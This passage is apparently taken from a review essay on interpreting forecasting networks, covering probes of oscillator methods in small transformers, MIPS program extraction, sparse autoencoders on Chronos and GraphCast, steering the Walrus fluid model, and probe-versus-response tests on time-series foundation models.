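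| 0.5 | 0.8776 | 0.875 |
| 2 | −0.416 | −1 |

The methods give nearly the same predictions over short time steps, but the training data included steps as long as a full period. A network that forecasts accurately over those long steps can't be using a cubic Taylor approximation for all of them.

The intermediates are harder to tell apart than the forecasts because AΔt determines e^(AΔt) and, for steps shorter than a period, e^(AΔt) also determines AΔt. A sufficiently flexible probe that found one matrix would therefore find the others. The study's linear probes can distinguish the matrices only because they test which form the network stores most directly.

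### Four criteria and 25 networks

Kantamneni and colleagues applied four criteria to test whether a network uses a particular method. If it does, a probe should recover the method's intermediate quantity, and networks that encode this quantity better should forecast better. The quantity should also explain most of the variation in some hidden state, and changing it inside the network should change the output predictably.

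| Measure | Linear multistep | Taylor | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe score among the networks (R²) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between encoding and forecast quality | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of a hidden state's variation explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Share of networks that beat guessing after the intervention | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

For the third criterion, they reversed the probe and predicted the hidden state from the intermediate. They call a high score weak causal evidence because, they argue, a hidden state is unlikely to encode something the network doesn't use. The argument is sensible, but the measurement is still a correlation because they didn't change anything in the network.

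The last row comes from an intervention that replaced a hidden state with a version rebuilt entirely from the intermediate, then let the network finish its forecast. With the matrix exponential, 18 of the 25 networks still did better than always predicting the average of the data. That is an easy standard to meet, and each rival method met it in 11 networks. The size of the errors is more convincing, since the matrix exponential's were about a tenth of the rivals'.

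In a stricter test, Kantamneni and colleagues changed the time step or frequency used to calculate the intermediate, rebuilt the hidden state, and checked whether the network forecast an oscillator with the new value. In the example above, changing the internal time step from 0.5 to 2 should move the forecast from 0.878 to −0.416 if the network uses the matrix exponential, and to −1 if it uses the cubic Taylor step. They show detailed results of changing the time step in two networks. The matrix exponential did best in both, even though they chose one of the networks because its hidden states fitted the rival methods best.

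To find out why the rivals scored as well as they did, they also generated artificial hidden states from the matrix exponential alone and applied the probes to those. The rival intermediates scored close to what they had in the real networks, although they played no part in generating the data. This makes sense because the matrix exponential is the sum of all the Taylor terms, (AΔt)ʲ/j!. The rival encodings may therefore be by-products of the matrix exponential, though the experiment can't rule out that a network combines several methods.

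### The matrix without the equation

There is good evidence that these networks use the matrix. The experiments don't establish that a network works out A from the data and then calculates its exponential, as the name "matrix exponential" suggests, because a network can also get the matrix directly from past readings, without any equation of motion.

Suppose an oscillator with ω = 1 advances by a quarter of a period at each step, and its first three states are (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0). The only 2×2 matrix that turns the first state into the second and the second into the third is [0, 1; −1, 0], which gives (0, 1) as the next state. Finding this matrix takes only linear algebra, which would work equally well for any other linear system.

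Kantamneni and colleagues also found that networks trained only on springs that oscillate as they lose energy could forecast springs with so much damping that they return to rest without oscillating. They take this as a sign that the networks use a numerical method suited to both. A network that estimates a linear map from the context would generalise in the same way.

Results on their own criteria were much weaker for damped oscillators. The scores for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.16, and the paper gives no figure for interventions. The linear multistep method scored almost as high, at 0.51, 0.44 and 0.15. Even together, the three intermediates explained less than a quarter of the variation in the hidden states.

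One reason may be that the damped series used shorter time steps, at most about 0.48 when ω is 1. With steps that short, approximate methods are nearly exact, as in the first row of the earlier comparison. Damped motion also fades, so a network can forecast its later part well without much precision. The matrices also contain more varying numbers to encode. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the networks may instead use a method that isn't on their list, which none of the four criteria could identify.

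The study covered only small transformers with one attention head, on data without noise. It is more useful as an example of how to test a claim about mechanism than as evidence about how larger forecasters work.

### A program that can replace the network

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) turned small recurrent networks into Python programs. Their method, MIPS, first looks for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly. It then simplifies the network, mostly by changing the coordinates of its hidden state in ways that don't affect the output, and rounds weights that are within 0.01 of a whole number.

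Next, MIPS tries to interpret the hidden states as bits or integers. For example, if a hidden number takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, all the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so each value is 1.5k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5. The program can store k instead. The network's update rule becomes a lookup table of integers, and symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces the table.

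In a network that adds binary numbers, the hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of an output bit and a carry bit. People add on paper the same way, by writing down one digit and carrying another. The new carry is 1 if at least two of the three bits being added (one from each number and the old carry) are 1.

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. These programs are evidence of how the networks work because their variables come from the networks' hidden states and their formulas from the networks' updates to those states. The networks were perfectly accurate too, but matching their accuracy would not be enough, since a program can give the same answers by a different method. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, wrote correct programs for 30 of the tasks from examples, and those programs are not evidence of how the networks work.

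All the tasks used lists of bits or integers, and Michaud and colleagues kept the networks as small as possible. A network that forecasts temperature may have no clusters to convert. Because of the rounding, the program describes the simplified network, so it should be compared with the original network on new inputs.

### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody can list every method that a forecaster with hundreds of millions of parameters might use. Researchers therefore often start by looking for meaningful quantities in its activations, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained to describe each set of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. In Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, it has the form

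z = TopK(W₁(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W₂z + b

Here x is the list of activations and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the matrices W and the lists of constants b and c to make x̂ close to x. Each entry of z measures how strongly one pattern, called a feature, is present. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Mishra's version describes 1,024 activations from Chronos with 8,192 features, of which at most 64 are active at a time.

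Mishra labelled the features by comparing their activity with known properties of artificial series. A feature that is active when a series jumps upwards gets the label "upward level shift". About 17% of the features received a label. These labels are correlational evidence. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) also provides correlational evidence, using probes for seven concepts, including trends and level shifts.

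TimeSAE also uses a sparse autoencoder, but Oublal and colleagues apply it to the series rather than to the model's activations. They change a feature, convert the result back into a series and run the model on it. This can show how the output responds to a concept, but it tests the model's behaviour and can't locate anything inside the model.

In each of 392 experiments on Chronos, Mishra set one feature to zero, replaced the model's original activations with the resulting reconstruction, and measured the forecast error. The error rose every time, which he takes as proof that Chronos uses every feature tested.

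The results for at least one layer may have a different explanation. When Mishra removed each of 200 features separately from the last layer of the encoder, which processes the context, the error rose by an average of 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. So many different features are unlikely to be almost equally important. When he removed them cumulatively, the error hardly changed, from 3.59 to 3.58.

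Every experiment also replaced the original activations with an imperfect reconstruction, and that alone could explain a constant rise in error. Mishra doesn't report the obvious control of inserting the reconstruction with every feature left in place.

The middle of the encoder provides better evidence. Removing one feature there raised the error by 38.61, about 30 times the median, which is too much to be explained by the error added by reconstruction. Many labelled features in that layer respond to sudden changes, and Mishra concludes that Chronos relies on detecting such changes rather than on periodic patterns. That conclusion is too strong, because the experiments used one family of datasets and the layer may be important for reasons other than its change-related features.

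### From features to circuits

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. A circuit would explain more of a forecaster's method than a list of features does, because it includes the steps between input and output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes activation patching, a common way to find circuits. The investigator runs the model on two slightly different inputs, copies one component's activation from one run into the other, and checks how the output changes.

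Moving activations between two runs could test whether Chronos copies earlier values the way induction heads do. The two inputs could be the earlier series 1, 3, 2, 5, 1, 3, 2 and the same series with 9 in place of 5. If one attention head does the copying, moving its activation from the second run into the first should shift the forecast from 5 towards 9, while moving the activations of other heads should have little effect.

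Mishra leaves circuits in Chronos to future work and cites only one earlier mechanistic study of a time-series transformer, which examined a small classifier. The evidence that Chronos copies therefore still comes mostly from its behaviour. A circuit found by patching would also need to be tested on other series, because *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such circuits can depend strongly on the dataset, the pair of inputs and how the output is measured.

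### Storm features in GraphCast

The weather model GraphCast represents the atmosphere on a mesh of 40,962 points, with 512 activations at each point. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on these activations and found features that match hurricanes, seasons and the daily cycle. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) compares such features with the physical properties of cyclones, but this evidence is again correlational.

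Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, tested whether GraphCast's forecasts depend on two of the features. One is active where there are signs of convection (rising moist air), and the other where air near the surface rotates strongly. They changed each feature's activity f near a storm according to

f′ = f + (α − 1)·max(f − f₀, 0)

where f₀ is the usual activity at that place and season without a storm. If f is 5 and f₀ is 2, setting α to 0 returns the activity to 2, and setting α to 2 raises it to 8. They repeated the change every six hours of the forecast.

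Across seven storms that had intensified rapidly, returning the convection feature to normal reduced the predicted fall in central pressure by a median of 2.5 hPa, and returning the rotation feature to normal reduced it by a median of 3.0 hPa. The same change to control features, which were active equally often but had no physical connection to the storm, had a median effect below 0.1 hPa. This is good evidence that GraphCast's storm forecasts depend on these two specific features. It doesn't show that GraphCast calculates convection, because Gu and Last chose the features' labels from statistical associations.

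GraphCast tends to predict too little intensification, so they also tried strengthening the features. Strengthening the convection feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51% with the best α for each storm, but choosing that α requires knowing the outcome. When they chose α using the other six storms, the median error was 7.4 hPa, worse than the unmodified forecast's 6.4 hPa. The rotation feature did much better, with an error of 2.5 hPa, although a simple statistical correction did slightly better still, at 2.3 hPa.

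Another experiment found an important feature with no recognisable physical meaning. It is active at the same points of GraphCast's mesh whatever the weather, even when the investigator shifts all the weather to a different longitude. Removing it increased the error in two-day forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface by 19%. Removing another fixed feature, which covered a similar area, had almost no effect. An investigator who tested only physical quantities would have missed a substantial part of how GraphCast makes its forecasts.

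### Steering a simulated fluid

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) changed the output of Walrus, a transformer trained on simulations of many physical systems. They averaged its activations separately over flows with vortices and over smooth flows, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and adding a multiple of it to the activations during a forecast is called steering.

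Subtracting the vortex direction made vortices disappear, but this is weak evidence. Walrus predicts how the fluid changes from one step to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would also keep a smooth starting flow smooth. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the direction to smooth flows, and vortices formed. Directions they found the same way for diffusion and simulation speed also had the expected effects.

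The vortex direction also worked on other systems. In a simulated chemical reaction, which has no fluid to rotate, it turned moving spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has learned an abstract representation of rotation or spiralling. If so, it represents a shape that appears in many systems, not the law that produces vortices in a fluid.

Most of the evidence is pictures, and Fear and colleagues leave open whether the steered flows are physically possible. Some look doubtful. For example, subtracting one version of the vortex direction inverted the pressure pattern, although removing a vortex should have flattened it. A useful next test would compare how far steered flows and ordinary Walrus forecasts violate the equations of fluid motion.

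*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) measures the effect of steering more directly, in models that generate video. It uses only random seeds for which a ball rolls left without intervention, then pushes the activations towards "right" and counts how often the ball reverses direction. Because the seed is fixed, any reversal must be due to the edit. In every model tested, the ball reversed much more often than with a control edit. But controlling the ball's direction doesn't reveal how the model calculates the rest of its motion.

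### Parameters that a probe can read and a forecast ignores

Steering shows that an edit affects the output, but a law also predicts the size of the effect. *Dynamical Parameters* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured this size in nine time-series foundation models. It used generated pairs of series that shared the same random noise and differed in one parameter, such as a trend's slope or an oscillation's frequency. For each model, it recorded how well a linear probe could read the parameter and how far the forecast changed in the way the law requires.

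A response of 1 means the forecast changed by the right amount, 0 means no change in the right direction, and a negative value means a change in the opposite direction. If a trend steepens by 0.1 per step and the forecast steepens by only 0.046, the response is 0.46. Yang and colleagues then divided this value by the response of a reference forecaster that was given the law and the other parameters. They scaled the probe scores by a similar reference.

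| Model | Slope: probe | Slope: response | Frequency: probe | Frequency: response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| TimesFM 3 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| Moirai | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.03 |
| Time-MoE | 1.00 | −0.45 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Timer-XL | 1.00 | −0.82 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

A probe could read the trend's slope almost perfectly from Timer-XL, yet the model's forecasts became less steep when the trend became steeper. TimesFM 3's forecasts responded correctly, even though the probe read the slope poorly and a nonlinear probe did no better. So a probe's score was a bad guide to whether a model's forecasts followed a trend.

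Across seven laws and nine models, the probe score was above 0.95 in 42 of 63 cases, but the median response was only 0.46. For oscillations, models with better probe scores tended to respond better, so probes are still informative when the models differ in what they encode.

Yang and colleagues then looked for edits to the hidden state that would produce the correct response, and found one in every case, with a median response of 1.00. But when they changed the parameter in the input, the hidden state moved in almost entirely different directions. About 99.6% of that movement, measured by its squared size, was in directions that have no immediate effect on the forecast.

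They caution that these edits don't show which directions a model naturally uses. They calculated each edit by working backwards from the desired change in the forecast, and a hidden state has so many dimensions that some edit will usually produce that change. When they gave each series a target that belonged to another series, the edits had an equally simple structure in 51 of the 63 cases. The oscillator experiment avoids this problem because the hypothesis determines the edit. Once the investigator chooses a new time step, the matrix exponential determines both the new hidden state and the forecast that should follow.
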